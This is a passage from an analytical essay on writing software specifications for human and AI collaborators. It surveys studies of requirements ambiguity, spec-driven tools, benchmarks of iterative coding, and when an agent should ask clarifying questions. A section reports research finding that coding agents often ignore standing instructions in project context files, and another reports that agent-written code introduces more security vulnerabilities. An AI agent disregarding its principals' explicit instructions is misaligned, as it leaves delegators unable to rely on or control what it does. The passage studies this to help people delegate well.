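A specification can be full of ambiguous sentences and still cause few misunderstandings. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (De Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) studied a failed Dutch project to build a large data-processing system. The client cancelled the project in 2009, after it had taken more than 40,000 hours of work, four times the estimate. By then, an independent test team had reported over 100 blocking problems, and the company building the system was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

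De Bruijn and Dekkers first checked how ambiguous the requirements were by giving a sample of 102 of the document's 279 to three experienced professionals who knew nothing about the project. Each wrote down the interpretation that seemed most fitting, and then they met to compare. An interpretation counted as different only if an argument or example supported it. The three agreed on 36 requirements, had two interpretations of 41, and each had their own interpretation of the remaining 25. Almost two thirds of the sample was ambiguous in practice to people with about the same background as the developers.

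They then looked for the cause of 40 of the 109 most serious problems, including all five that had looked most like the result of ambiguity:

| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| The program was wrong, as the developers acknowledged | 27 |
| No requirement covered the matter | 5 |
| The feature existed but the testers hadn't found it | 3 |
| Nobody could reproduce the problem | 3 |
| The testers wanted a new feature | 1 |
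| The requirement was ambiguous | 1 |

The one problem they blamed on ambiguity concerned a requirement that certain processing finish "within a reasonable time frame". By the earlier definitions, this is vague rather than ambiguous. The developers spent about 550 hours speeding up the processing, and it was still unclear what speed would be acceptable. Five problems came from missing requirements. This fits AM-Bench's finding that omissions do more harm than ambiguities, although these counts are too small to prove much.

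The count probably misses some misreadings. De Bruijn and Dekkers blamed ambiguity only if the program satisfied a valid reading of the requirement, the testers rejected it because of a different valid reading, and clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement. If a developer misread a sentence and then accepted the testers' reading, the problem could have been counted among the 27 acknowledged errors. Other cases were borderline. In one, the testers complained that the application lacked the keyboard control that the requirements demanded. The developers had built keyboard controls, but not the ones the testers expected. De Bruijn and Dekkers classed this as a feature the testers hadn't found, but someone else might call it a gap in the requirements that the two sides filled differently.

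Even if the true number was several times higher, ambiguity caused far fewer problems than the state of the document suggests. The most likely reason is that the developers knew from the start that the requirements were unclear. They held workshops with the client, budgeted at 180 hours, and wrote an elaborate design. These steps were not a complete safeguard, because the client never formally agreed to the design and the testers went back to the original requirements. The project's records also don't show how much of the 30,000-hour overrun was spent on clarification, so ambiguity may have taken up a lot of time without causing many of the final defects.

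De Bruijn and Dekkers repeat a warning from earlier research that the main danger is "unconscious disambiguation", in which a developer settles on one reading of a sentence without noticing another. Developers don't raise these sentences at a workshop because they haven't noticed the ambiguity. The study also covers only one project, which had an unusually obvious problem. A specification that looks clear may be riskier, because it gives developers less reason to call a meeting.

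### Writing for a colleague and for an AI

People who delegate to a colleague usually expect to talk to them again, and they write with that in mind. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 16 professionals at their own institution, Google DeepMind, each describe a project twice, once for a colleague and once for an AI. The participants were software engineers, researchers and designers with long experience of AI tools. Each picked a project that would take a few months and imagined handing it to a new team member. They had 20 minutes for each version, and the researchers varied the order.

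The versions for the AI averaged 346 words (standard deviation 220), against 175 (standard deviation 132) for the colleague. Both versions usually covered the project's purpose, goals and milestones. For a colleague, participants tended to suggest directions, ask questions and explain why the work was worth doing. For the AI, all of them specified the outputs in detail, and half listed the sources it should use. Many also set conditions for it to stop and report. One participant asked for a daily update on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next.

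They wrote more partly because they expected the AI to follow the wording of an instruction and miss its purpose. One worried that if he only told it to use a database, it would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. They also expected the AI to pick one interpretation and continue without checking. Several listed sources because they didn't trust the AI's general knowledge of their subject. A participant planning a home renovation named the city departments the AI should consult, but said he wouldn't hire a person who didn't already know to go to the planning department.

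Some of the difference has nothing to do with trust. Participants considered a colleague's attention valuable and thought it rude to hand over too much material, so they cut their notes down. They assumed that an AI could read everything and wouldn't mind. They also tried to motivate colleagues but felt no need to motivate an AI. A 175-word brief for a colleague may therefore leave out things the writer would have liked to include, and a 346-word brief for an AI may contain things it didn't need.

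The participants didn't want to keep writing like this. Their ideal AI would question a weak plan and help them work out what they wanted, as a good colleague might. They would still be able to be blunt with it and give it as much material as they liked. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an AI could show a rough draft or do a small trial run before starting the full task, and agree with the user on when to check in.

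Nobody carried out any of these projects, so the study shows what experienced users thought an AI needed to be told, but not whether the longer descriptions would have produced results closer to their intent. A detailed list of outputs might prevent a misunderstanding, or it might commit the AI to a plan that the writer would have dropped after seeing the first results. The colleague was also imaginary, so nobody asked questions about the short versions. Several projects, such as literature reviews, involved little or no programming.

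The participants' expectations also came from older models. The researchers told them to assume the best models then available, listed as Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Petridis and colleagues expected step-by-step instructions to become less necessary as models got better at inferring intent. But people may keep writing them for some time, since the participants based their instructions on habits formed with earlier tools.

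## The view that the specification should be written out first

The professionals in the Google DeepMind study wrote longer instructions for an AI than for a colleague. Supporters of writing the specification first would want longer instructions for any collaborator, with the delegator settling the requirements in writing before anyone codes. They argue that loose wording makes it harder for writers to notice their own mistakes, and that those mistakes take more work to correct once there is code.

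### Why settle the requirements early

*On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is the classic warning about loose wording. Dijkstra was answering people who hoped that instructing computers in ordinary language would spare them the care that programming languages require. He replied that the job requires the same care in any language. A formal notation has a few simple rules that exclude many kinds of nonsense. English has no such protection, and he thought its apparent naturalness came down to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". A good example is the faulty definition of a line that Meyer found in Goodenough and Gerhart's careful description.

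Dijkstra also denied that a more capable machine would simply take over part of the work. When two parties divide a job, they have to communicate, and changing how they communicate can add work for both. A delegator who types one sentence instead of a program still has to decide what the program should do, and also has to find out what the collaborator understood.

Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in ordinary language would be as hard to build as to use. He was too pessimistic about building them, since such machines now exist and produce working programs every day. His point that ordinary language can hide nonsense still applies, but it gives only limited support to written specifications. He wanted people to use formal symbols, and a long document in English can hide nonsense just as a short one can.

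In *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, Daniel Berry tries to estimate how much code has to be changed when programmers start too soon. Berry teaches requirements engineering at the University of Waterloo, where most of his students have already had programming jobs in industry. For about 15 years he has told them about a boss who orders programmers to start coding while the boss finds out what the customer wants. Some students in each class have worked under such an order, and even those who say the head start worked have always had to change some of the early code. Berry then calls out percentages, and students raise their hands at the share of the code they saw change. A few choose 10%, more choose 20%, 30% or 40%, and the number drops off at 50%.

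Berry uses the lowest figure, 10%, and assumes that correcting a requirements mistake during coding costs ten times as much as writing that code correctly in the first place. If the early version costs C, the total is:

C + (10 × 0.1 × C) = 2C

The head start has doubled the cost. If 30% of the code has to change, the total is 4C.

This calculation is weaker than it looks. Berry reports no counts from the show of hands, and the students are relying on memory. The factor of ten is the median of published estimates, which range from 5 in one source to 100 in another. Those estimates compare fixing a mistake during coding with fixing it during requirements work, but Berry applies the factor to the cost of writing the code. If correcting a sentence in the requirements takes one minute, fixing the same mistake in the code takes ten, which will not double the cost of a project. The students' experience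 supports the more modest conclusion that code written before anyone knows the requirements usually needs changing, often by a fifth or more.

The published estimates also come from people correcting code that they or their teammates wrote. Berry suspects that AI-written code takes more work to correct because nobody on the team knows it, a hypothesis he says would be very hard to test. But an agent can rewrite a program in minutes, which could make corrections much less work. And the calculation assumes that the boss can return with a complete list, although some requirements emerge only when people try the program.

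In a 2026 article for the technical publisher O'Reilly, Markus Eisele argues that when code is quick to produce, a loose specification becomes more tempting and the extra work it causes is harder to see. The delegator gets a program almost at once, then has to review it, explain the intention again, rerun the tests, find the next gap and repeat. As an invented example, suppose a rough prompt takes 5 minutes to write, a fuller specification takes 45, and each round of correction takes 15. The fuller specification saves time if it prevents at least three rounds.

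Eisele also thinks slow human programming used to expose vague requirements. A reviewer would notice an unusual case, or a senior engineer would supply a requirement from memory. An agent can build a plausible system before anyone has agreed on what it should do. If it then passes its work to a second agent, that agent treats any misreading as fact and builds on it.

Eisele expects the total cost to be lowest at an intermediate level of detail, with more detail for predictable work such as converting data and less for exploratory work, where too much detail removes the flexibility that makes an agent useful. He explains how a loose specification can cost more in the end, but he offers no measurements of how often it does.

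### Specification-driven development

Several companies now offer tools for specification-driven development, in which the delegator and an AI agent first produce a set of documents, and the agent then writes the code from them. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in over 73,000 public projects on GitHub, almost all added in 2025 or later.

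GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) gives "add photo sharing to my app" as an example of a request that forces an agent to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Two prominent tools, GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, divide the work into stages, and the delegator can correct the result of each stage before the agent starts the next.

| Stage | What it produces | Spec Kit command | Kiro file | What the delegator checks |
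|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the program should do, and for whom | `/speckit.specify` | `requirements.md` | Whether this is the program they want |
| Design | The architecture and technology | `/speckit.plan` | `design.md` | Whether it fits the real constraints |
| Tasks | Small pieces of work to build and test separately | `/speckit.tasks` | `tasks.md` | Whether anything is missing |
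| Code | The program, one task at a time | `/speckit.implement` | None | Each small change |

Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* lists two more steps. The delegator can first record principles for the whole project in a document called the constitution. After the requirements stage, a "clarify" command makes the agent ask about gaps and add the answers to the specification. Kiro's *Feature Specs* describes a similar check for ambiguities, conflicts and gaps. In Kiro's faster mode, Quick Spec, the agent asks its questions at the start and then produces all three documents without stopping for approval.

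In both tools the agent drafts the documents, usually from a short description. A wrong guess is easier to spot in a page of English than in a thousand lines of code, but if the delegator approves the draft without reading it, the agent has still filled the gaps by itself. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found 27 prompts that asked an agent to write a specification. Their median length was 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". Only 39% of the lines added to the projects came from changes that referred to an existing specification.

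There is little evidence on how much the method reduces divergence, and much of it comes from people who promote the tools. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a guide for practitioners, cites studies in which specifications refined by people reduced errors by up to 50%, but that is only the best result. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of them makers of such tools, and studied Reddit discussions and 266 active projects. Practitioners reported that agents behaved more reliably but that planning and review took more effort. They used the method selectively, mainly for new features. Many also put implementation details in their specifications, which may help the agent but makes the document go out of date sooner. The study didn't measure whether the finished programs came closer to what the delegators wanted.

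### What sentence patterns fix

Kiro writes requirements in the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS), a set of sentence patterns that Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published in 2009. They had noticed, while analysing airworthiness regulations for a jet engine's control system, that the well-written requirements shared a similar structure. With these patterns, "the app should let people share photos" might become five requirements:

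| Pattern | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Always applies | The app SHALL accept photos of up to 20 MB | What happens to a larger photo |
| Event | WHEN a user shares a photo, the app SHALL show it to the people the user chose | Whether those people can pass it on |
| State | WHILE the phone is offline, the app SHALL hold shared photos and send them later | Whether they survive a restart |
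| Optional feature | WHERE the app has paid accounts, the app SHALL keep their photos at full resolution | What happens when someone stops paying |
| Unwanted event | IF an upload fails, THEN the app SHALL cancel it and tell the user | How long to wait before calling it a failure |

The original sentence didn't cover failed uploads, phones without a connection or who could see a photo. The patterns prompt the writer to consider such cases. They also separate the condition from the response, so a tester knows what to set up and what to look for.

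Requirements in this form can still be ambiguous, although Kiro's documentation calls them unambiguous, because the words inside each pattern are ordinary English. The requirements can also conflict. If the phone loses its connection during an upload, one rule requires the app to hold the photo and send it later, while another requires it to cancel the upload. None of the five mentions the location data that phones often store in photos, and a writer who hadn't thought of it could fill in every pattern and still leave it out. The patterns also work poorly for qualities such as maintainability, which are hard to express as a response to a condition.

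### When the specification becomes as complex as the code

Closing these gaps takes more sentences, which have gaps of their own. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all, Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a specification precise enough for an agent to reliably implement ends up being code, or prose that closely resembles it.

Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published Symphony's specification and invited people to have an agent build the program from it in any programming language. The document lists data fields, gives the formula for the delay between retries, and includes whole procedures in something close to code. It is one sixth as long as OpenAI's own version. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even when it ran without errors,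 it made no progress on a test job that asked only for an empty repository.

Gonzalez also points to YAML, a widely used data format with an extremely detailed specification and a set of tests for checking programs against it. Most programs that implement YAML still don't conform fully. Gonzalez doubts that writing a specification makes people think harder, because someone who writes one to save time will probably skip the difficult thinking that would have made it useful.

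One failed build in a less common language is weak evidence, and plain bugs don't prove that the specification was incomplete. The general argument is stronger. If two programs behave differently and the delegator cares which one they get, the specification has to distinguish them. A specification that settled every such choice would be very detailed. *The Specification Spectrum* similarly notes that machine-checkable specifications are often longer and harder to write than the program itself.

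Defenders of written specifications can reply that a specification doesn't have to be that complete, because it only has to cover what the collaborator would otherwise get wrong. A delegator who wants customers listed by surname doesn't have to explain how to sort a list. The DevIntent programs all put prime factors in ascending order without an instruction to do so, but a delegator who wanted a program to reverse any string that contained no letters would have had to ask for it.

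Eisele suggests asking an agent for the smallest specification from which another agent could safely build the program, listing its assumptions, open questions and anything out of scope. A different agent then looks for ways to satisfy the text while violating its intent.

The reply shows that a useful specification can be much simpler than the code. But the delegator now has to predict what the collaborator will get wrong, including things that seem too obvious to mention. Different collaborators may also get different things wrong.

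### Moving a specification between agents

Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, tested whether a specification written with one agent works for another. They asked several agents to build a tool to convert Oracle database scripts into scripts for PostgreSQL, another database system. Each agent wrote a specification and built the tool from it. The researchers then had some agents build the tool from another agent's specification, and evaluated the tools on 1,802 Oracle scripts whose PostgreSQL equivalents were known.

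Kiro's specification was about 1,597 lines long and Gemini's about 193. In the table, text overlap and structural similarity measure how closely each tool's output matches the known PostgreSQL version, where 1 is a perfect match. Valid SQL is the share of output scripts with correct syntax.

| Agent building the tool | Specification | Text overlap | Valid SQL | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
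| Kiro | Kiro's | 0.37 | 34% | 0.21 |
| Kiro | Gemini's | 0.71 | 44% | 0.31 |
| Gemini | Gemini's | 0.73 | 46% | 0.69 |
| Gemini | Kiro's, first run | 0.68 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Gemini | Kiro's, second run | 0.04 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Copilot | Copilot's | 0.75 | 44% | 0.26 |
| Copilot | Kiro's | 0.69 | 43% | 0.55 |
| Copilot | Gemini's | 0.67 | 63% | 0.51 |

Kiro did better with Gemini's specification than with its own, which was eight times as long. Gemini produced almost no valid SQL from Kiro's specification in either run, while Copilot could use both specifications.

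Missing information doesn't fully explain Gemini's failure. When Gemini first rewrote Kiro's specification in its own preferred form, 44% of the output was valid SQL. The same step reduced Copilot's share from 43% to 14%, so rewriting doesn't always help. Giving Copilot a summary of Kiro's specification left the share of valid SQL about the same but lowered structural similarity from 0.55 to 0.24.

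The experiment doesn't show why the longer specification did worse. Important parts can be easy to miss in a long document, and there is more room for contradictions. Eisele cites research showing that models become less reliable as their input grows, and adds that an agent may mistake old plans and examples for current instructions.

These results are less precise than the count of 1,802 scripts suggests, because each row describes a single tool and one unlucky build affects every script. Outcomes can also vary widely between runs: Gemini's two runs from Kiro's specification scored 0.68 and 0.04 on text overlap. The specifications differed in content and organisation as well as length. The results are good evidence that length alone doesn't make a specification better, but they don't show that shorter ones are better in general.

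GitHub advertises that Spec Kit users can switch freely between agents. The files may transfer without trouble, but the new agent may not do as well with them.

### Whether agents follow written instructions

Even a clear requirement has no effect if the collaborator ignores it. Many projects keep standing instructions for agents in a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 621 versions of these files with 6,541 changes agents made to 268 public projects.

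A language model selected instructions that were explicit, called for a concrete action and would leave evidence in the project's files. An instruction to run a style checker, for example, didn't qualify, because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it. A second model wrote scripts to check whether agents had followed the selected instructions. The researchers could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant change.

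The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, which explains part of this split. But among instructions that applied to at least five changes, agents still followed 86.2% either always or never. A delegator who finds that an agent followed a few instructions therefore learns little about whether it followed the others.

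The compliance figures are rough because the checking scripts were often wrong. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of them and found that only 71.3% checked what the instruction required. The most common fault was to treat an example in the instruction as a literal requirement, which could make a compliant agent appear noncompliant. Many scripts also passed any change in which they found no violation, so they could miss real violations. They also examined whole files, so an agent could fail because of code that was there before it started.

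The researchers also did not observe the same agents without the instructions. An agent may have followed a naming convention because the convention is common, in which case the instruction made no difference.

A more detailed specification may not help when an agent disobeys a clear instruction. Voria and colleagues recommend putting one concrete behaviour in each instruction and avoiding qualifiers such as "when appropriate". They also suggest, more tentatively, that projects use software to enforce some conventions, for example by rejecting a change whose description is in the wrong format.

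## The view that intent is found by building

Writing the specification first works only if the delegator knows the requirements. Supporters of building early argue that delegators often can't know them until they have a program to react to, so the collaborator should quickly produce a version that is easy to change or throw away.

### Why building changes the specification

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, made the best-known case for this view in his essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He thought the hardest part of building software was deciding precisely what to build. INNOQ's *The Mythical Man Month* (2004) quotes his explanation, "the client does not know what he wants." Clients have rarely thought about the problem in enough detail, and usually don't know which questions they need to answer. In a passage that appears in Tyner Blain's *Software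 Silver Bullet* (2006), Brooks calls it impossible for a client, even with an engineer's help, to specify a program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

Brooks therefore recommended rapid prototypes, which perform a program's main functions but do not handle exceptional cases or invalid input. The client tries the prototype and revises the request.

Even a client who knows what they want may have to revise the specification, because programming can reveal facts that nobody had when writing it. William Swartout and Robert Balzer gave two reasons for this in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982). First, the available technology may not support what the specification requires. For example, a stack is a list that a program adds to and removes from at one end only. In principle it can grow forever, but if a programmer stores it in a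 fixed-size array, it can fill up, and the specification then needs a rule for a full stack. Second, the technology may provide more than the specification requires. If a programmer builds a text editor's search command from an existing pattern-matching routine, the client may want to keep some features of the routine that nobody asked for. It is then hard to tell whether the client has discovered a requirement they always had or acquired a new one.

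Peter Naur, whose line-breaking problem Meyer examined, had a different reason to doubt that documents are enough. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of how the program solves the problem, which he called a theory. He contrasted this with the more common idea that programming produces a program and certain other texts (quoted in Third Bit's *Programming as Theory Building*, 2016). He gave the example of a team extending another team's compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The second team had full documentation and could consult the original programmers, but still proposed patches that would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw this at once, and saw that the design already offered simple ways to do the same things. The reading notes *Peter Naur* reproduce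 his conclusion that a program decays when programmers modify it without properly grasping its theory.

Naur's argument is about the people who write the program, so it doesn't show that delegators learn what they want by watching. A delegator who never reads an agent's code doesn't acquire the theory, and a new agent may have to reconstruct it from records. *Take It From Here* (2026) tests agents in this position by giving them a project's files, its earlier history and a new request. They must work out which old requirements still apply.

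Berry and Wing (1984) suggested a simpler reason why prototypes help. People had produced good software both by specifying first and by prototyping first, and in both cases they were thinking carefully about the problem for the second time when they wrote the final program. If the main benefit comes from thinking the problem through twice, a delegator who glances at an AI-written prototype and approves it gets little of it.

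### When a first version takes minutes

Prototypes used to take days or weeks of a programmer's time. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents build websites from short requests and revise them twice. The coding agent Claude Code took about 65 minutes per project, while the fastest of the four companies that built Simula's system took 65 days. The jobs are not equivalent, because the websites needed no server and ran on simulated data. Still, it is now practical for delegators to discard a first version or ask for several.

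In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, named an extreme form of this "vibe coding". He told a model what he wanted, accepted all its changes without reading them, and pasted in any error messages without comment. Then he looked at the running program and asked for the next change. He thought this was not too bad for throwaway weekend projects. The term's meaning has since broadened. Baumann and colleagues apply it to sessions in which an agent wrote virtually all of the code that the developer kept, though some of those developers may have read every line. Such sessions made up 41% of an earlier release of SWE-chat.

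### What late requirements cost

If delegators discover requirements by seeing a program, some of the code they already have will need to change. *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), a blog post, describes how Jiang, Cheng and colleagues measured this in 3,553 SWE-chat sessions. They replayed each session's recorded edits to reconstruct the files at every step, and used two AI models to look for messages that introduced a requirement after the agent had started editing. For each such message, they counted how many lines of the agent's code disappeared or changed over the next five edits. They compared this count with those from up to three other points in the same session where the agent had written about as much code but no new requirement had arrived.

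On average, agents deleted or replaced 57.5 lines after a late requirement and 29.4 lines at the comparison points, a ratio of 1.96 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). Most of the discarded code had seemed settled, since 74% of the lines had survived at least three earlier edits.

The line counts are probably too high. In a validation check, only 40% of the counted lines were genuine cases, partly because moving or reformatting code can look like deleting it. A stricter measure that ignored such changes gave a similar ratio, 2.28. But when the researchers matched the comparison points more closely, the ratio fell to 1.66, and the interval just included a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. Code can also be expected to change more after a user asks for something new.

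The study gives mixed support to the idea that people find their intent by building. The models attributed 82.1% of the late requirements to the user's preferences and 16.0% to a reaction to what the agent had produced. But a message such as "make the list sortable" doesn't show whether the user had always wanted this or thought of it on seeing an unsorted list. The blog post therefore goes beyond the evidence when it interprets the preferences as things users could have said at the start, and the 16.0% is better read as a minimum.

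Late requirements also appear to be less common in this study than in others. Jiang and colleagues found them in 18 to 22% of the sessions that started from a clean state. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), which turns real sessions into test tasks, reports that 87.6% of the tasks draw on at least one message after the opening one. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because a later message may only clarify something, and sessions that make good test tasks are probably not typical. In one part of the second dataset, 33 of 40 later sessions, in which people returned to a project, introduced substantial changes to the requirements.

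Jiang and colleagues also tested two agents on 25 tasks, either giving them every constraint at the start or withholding one until they had built a first version. In the second round, agents changed an average of 9.3 lines if the constraint came late and 0.1 if they already had it. The final programs were almost as correct when the constraint came late (92.9%) as when it came first (95.0%). The blog post attributes the small drop to the rework, but with only 25 tasks it could easily be chance. One of the agents changed fewer lines in total when the constraint came late.

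In a second experiment, the researchers warned agents that a constraint would arrive in the next round, to see whether they would leave room for it. The difference was 0.16 lines, with an interval from −0.56 to 1.06, which is inconclusive. The warning didn't reveal what the constraint would be, so the agents had little to prepare for.

These results suggest that a delegator who forgets a constraint can usually add it later without much harm to the program. But the experimenters had settled every constraint in advance, so they measured the effect of stating a constraint late, not whether people ask for something better after seeing a first version.

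### Repairing a vague request

Asuka-Bench tests whether feedback can make up for a vague request. It has 50 web projects, each with a detailed requirements document that the agent doesn't see. The agent builds a first version from a short request, such as one for a shopping website with a product list, a cart and user accounts. A second AI model tries the site in a browser and checks it against the document. A simulated user then describes the failures, and the agent revises the site.

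Wang and colleagues compared three rounds of this with a single attempt from the full document. The table gives the share of checks that sites built with Claude Code passed, weighted by difficulty.

| Model | Full document, one attempt | Vague request, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.1% | 55.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1% | 49.7% | 80.3% | 88.1% |
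| GLM-5 | 50.1% | 40.8% | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 54.8% | 41.3% | 60.4% | 70.1% |

All six models in the comparison did worse at first when given the vague request, and better by round three. On one project, a page that ranks suppliers by quality and resources, Sonnet passed 6 of 16 checks in the first round, 11 in the second and 14 in the third. The page still failed when a user compared several suppliers in one chart or when the data made a chart impossible to draw.

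This is good evidence that feedback helps a lot, but weak evidence that it beats a detailed specification. The agents with the full document had no chance to fix ordinary bugs, while the others had two chances. A fair comparison would give both groups three rounds, and the agents with the full document might then do better still.

The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It had its full list of requirements from the start, checked every item and reported the failures clearly. A real user would try a few pages and might not notice that the cart accepts more items than the shop has in stock. Even with this help, the best combination of model and agent finished only 52% of the projects after three rounds, because a finished project had to pass every check. Sonnet finished them all when it had eight rounds.

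### Revising a growing program

Feedback helps less when each round changes the requirements. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 programming tasks of 5 to 15 rounds. Each round added, corrected or reversed a requirement, and the agent kept working on its own code. After each round, tests checked the new requirement and every earlier one that still applied. If any test failed, the attempt ended and the remaining rounds scored zero.

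Across 13 agents, counting the best of four attempts, the pass rate fell from 46.7% in the first round to 21.3% in the fifth and 7.7% in the tenth. Much of this fall comes from the scoring. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each round would pass five rounds in a row only 33% of the time, even if the work never got harder. The longest tasks may also have been harder from the start.

To separate these effects, Shen and colleagues also had agents attempt single rounds starting from a correct version of the program. The pass rate stayed between 52 and 57% from round three to round eight, so the later instructions were not much harder in themselves. Mistakes in the agents' own earlier code probably account for some of the remaining fall, but the comparison can't show how much, because only the continuous runs ended at the first failure.

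The kind of change also mattered. In the early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of changes that added something, 31.9% that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% that conflicted with an earlier requirement. Some agents left old behaviour in place after an instruction had replaced it, and the stronger agents sometimes broke features that had worked. A delegator who discovers their intent by building will often ask for corrections and conflicting changes. The best agents of late 2026 are newer than those tested and would probably do better.

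The two benchmarks differ partly because agents in Asuka-Bench learned what was wrong and could repair it, while agents in EvoCode-Bench could not recover from a failure. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might repair a broken program if it learned what had failed, but they deliberately did not score this ability.

In *SpecPath and Specification-Path Sensitivity* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that an agent may write correct code from one clean prompt but broken code when the user reaches the same requirements over several messages. Someone who has learned what they want from a prototype may therefore do better to write out the revised requirements and start again. This would combine building first with specifying first, as Brooks intended, although none of these experiments tested this approach.

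### What a demonstration leaves out

Delegators can find a gap by trying a program only if they can see the gap's effects. Suppose someone asks for a photo-sharing app, shares a picture and sees it appear on a friend's phone. The app seems to work, but anyone who guesses the picture's web address may be able to open it, and nothing on the screen shows this. Baumann and colleagues found that code written by agents introduced more security vulnerabilities than code written by people, so this is a practical concern for delegators who judge a program only by using it.

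Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a program loses data once in every 10,000 uses, a delegator who tries it 20 times has about a 0.2% chance of seeing it happen. If 1,000 people each used the program ten times a day, it would lose data about once a day. Other problems take time to appear. Simula's four systems all did their job on delivery, but two experts judged two of them hard to maintain, which the client could not have learned from a demonstration.

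More rounds of feedback don't help if nobody notices the problem. Asuka-Bench's simulated user checked edge cases and invalid input, and the agents still did worse on these than on ordinary functions in every combination tested. Most people who delegate programming would not test such cases at all, and a prototype of the kind Brooks described would deliberately not handle them.

A collaborator can make some hidden consequences visible, for instance by showing that a private photo opens in a browser where nobody has logged in. The delegator can then decide whether that is acceptable, but someone first has to realise that there is a decision to make.

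## The view that the collaborator should ask

A clarifying question can show the delegator a hidden choice before any code depends on it. Supporters think this avoids a weakness in each of the two earlier views. A delegator who writes the specification first has to predict what the collaborator will get wrong, while the collaborator can often see what the instructions leave out. If the delegator waits for a prototype instead, they notice only what shows up in use, whereas a question can be about anything, including whether a stranger who guesses a photo's web address should be able to open it.

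The case for asking is strongest when only the delegator knows the missing fact, because neither skill nor searching would reveal it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, expect such facts to exist however capable models become. They also point out that most coding benchmarks give a program based on a lucky guess the same score as one written after asking the right question, which gives developers little reason to train agents to ask.

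*SWE-Journey* (2026) describes a case in which asking a question led to a better repair. The administrator of an online forum, who doesn't code, reports that attachments display wrongly and that old files won't go away. A good repair has to record file locations in one consistent format. GPT-5.6 Sol started with this approach, but the administrator's vague follow-up messages led it to change course. Claude Opus 5 asked for clarification and kept the consistent format. The case was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a question helps.

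*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader measure, using the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified and a shorter, vaguer version of each written by GPT-4o. Agents worked from the full report, from the short one alone, or from the short one with a simulated user who had the full report. All six models solved significantly more problems from the short reports when they could question the user, with relative gains of up to 74%. A gain of that size would take a model from solving 20% of the problems to about 35%. When they could ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full reports, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%.

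These results show how much answers help, but not whether agents would ask when they need to, because the prompt in this experiment required them to ask. The simulated user could also tell them which files to change, which many people who report a problem could not do.

### When a question pays

Suppose the collaborator has a best guess about how to fill a gap. Let p be the chance that the guess is wrong, R the rework a wrong guess would cause, a the chance that the answer prevents this rework, and C the cost of interrupting the delegator. Going ahead without asking costs pR on average. Asking always costs C, and when the answer doesn't help, the rework remains, which adds p(1 − a)R. Asking is therefore cheaper if:

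C + p(1 − a)R < pR

This simplifies to:

p × R × a > C

In 1999, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied this kind of reasoning to mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the program can take the next step. His example was a program that read a user's email and could offer to arrange a meeting. It estimated how likely the user was to want this, then compared the benefits and drawbacks of acting, asking and doing nothing.

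Suppose a delegator wants an agent to remove duplicates from a list of customers and then build a mailing system on top of the result. The agent plans to keep one copy of each customer, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the delegator wants to drop every customer who appears twice. Fixing a wrong guess later would take two hours, and asking now has a 90% chance of preventing that rework. Asking therefore saves 0.3 × 120 × 0.9 = 32.4 minutes on average. This is more than the five minutes the interruption takes, so the agent should ask.

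The agent is also unsure whether the customers should stay in their original order. It estimates a 5% chance that they shouldn't, and changing the order later would take ten minutes. Asking would save 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.45 minutes on average, or 27 seconds, which doesn't justify a five-minute interruption. The agent should keep the original order and say so when it delivers the program.

The calculation leaves some things out. If the program deletes real customer records, or if nobody notices the wrong reading for a year, the harm could be much greater than the rework. Agents that rewrite code quickly make R smaller, so fewer questions are worth asking, but this applies only to mistakes that somebody finds. A second question asked in the same interruption might take the delegator only another half a minute, which brings it close to saving as much time as it takes.

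The hardest number to estimate is p. A collaborator who sees only one reading of the request will estimate it as zero, and so will never ask.

### Noticing the gap

In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the full report or the short one and let them decide whether to ask. A neutral prompt told them they could ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one told them that questions were critical to success.

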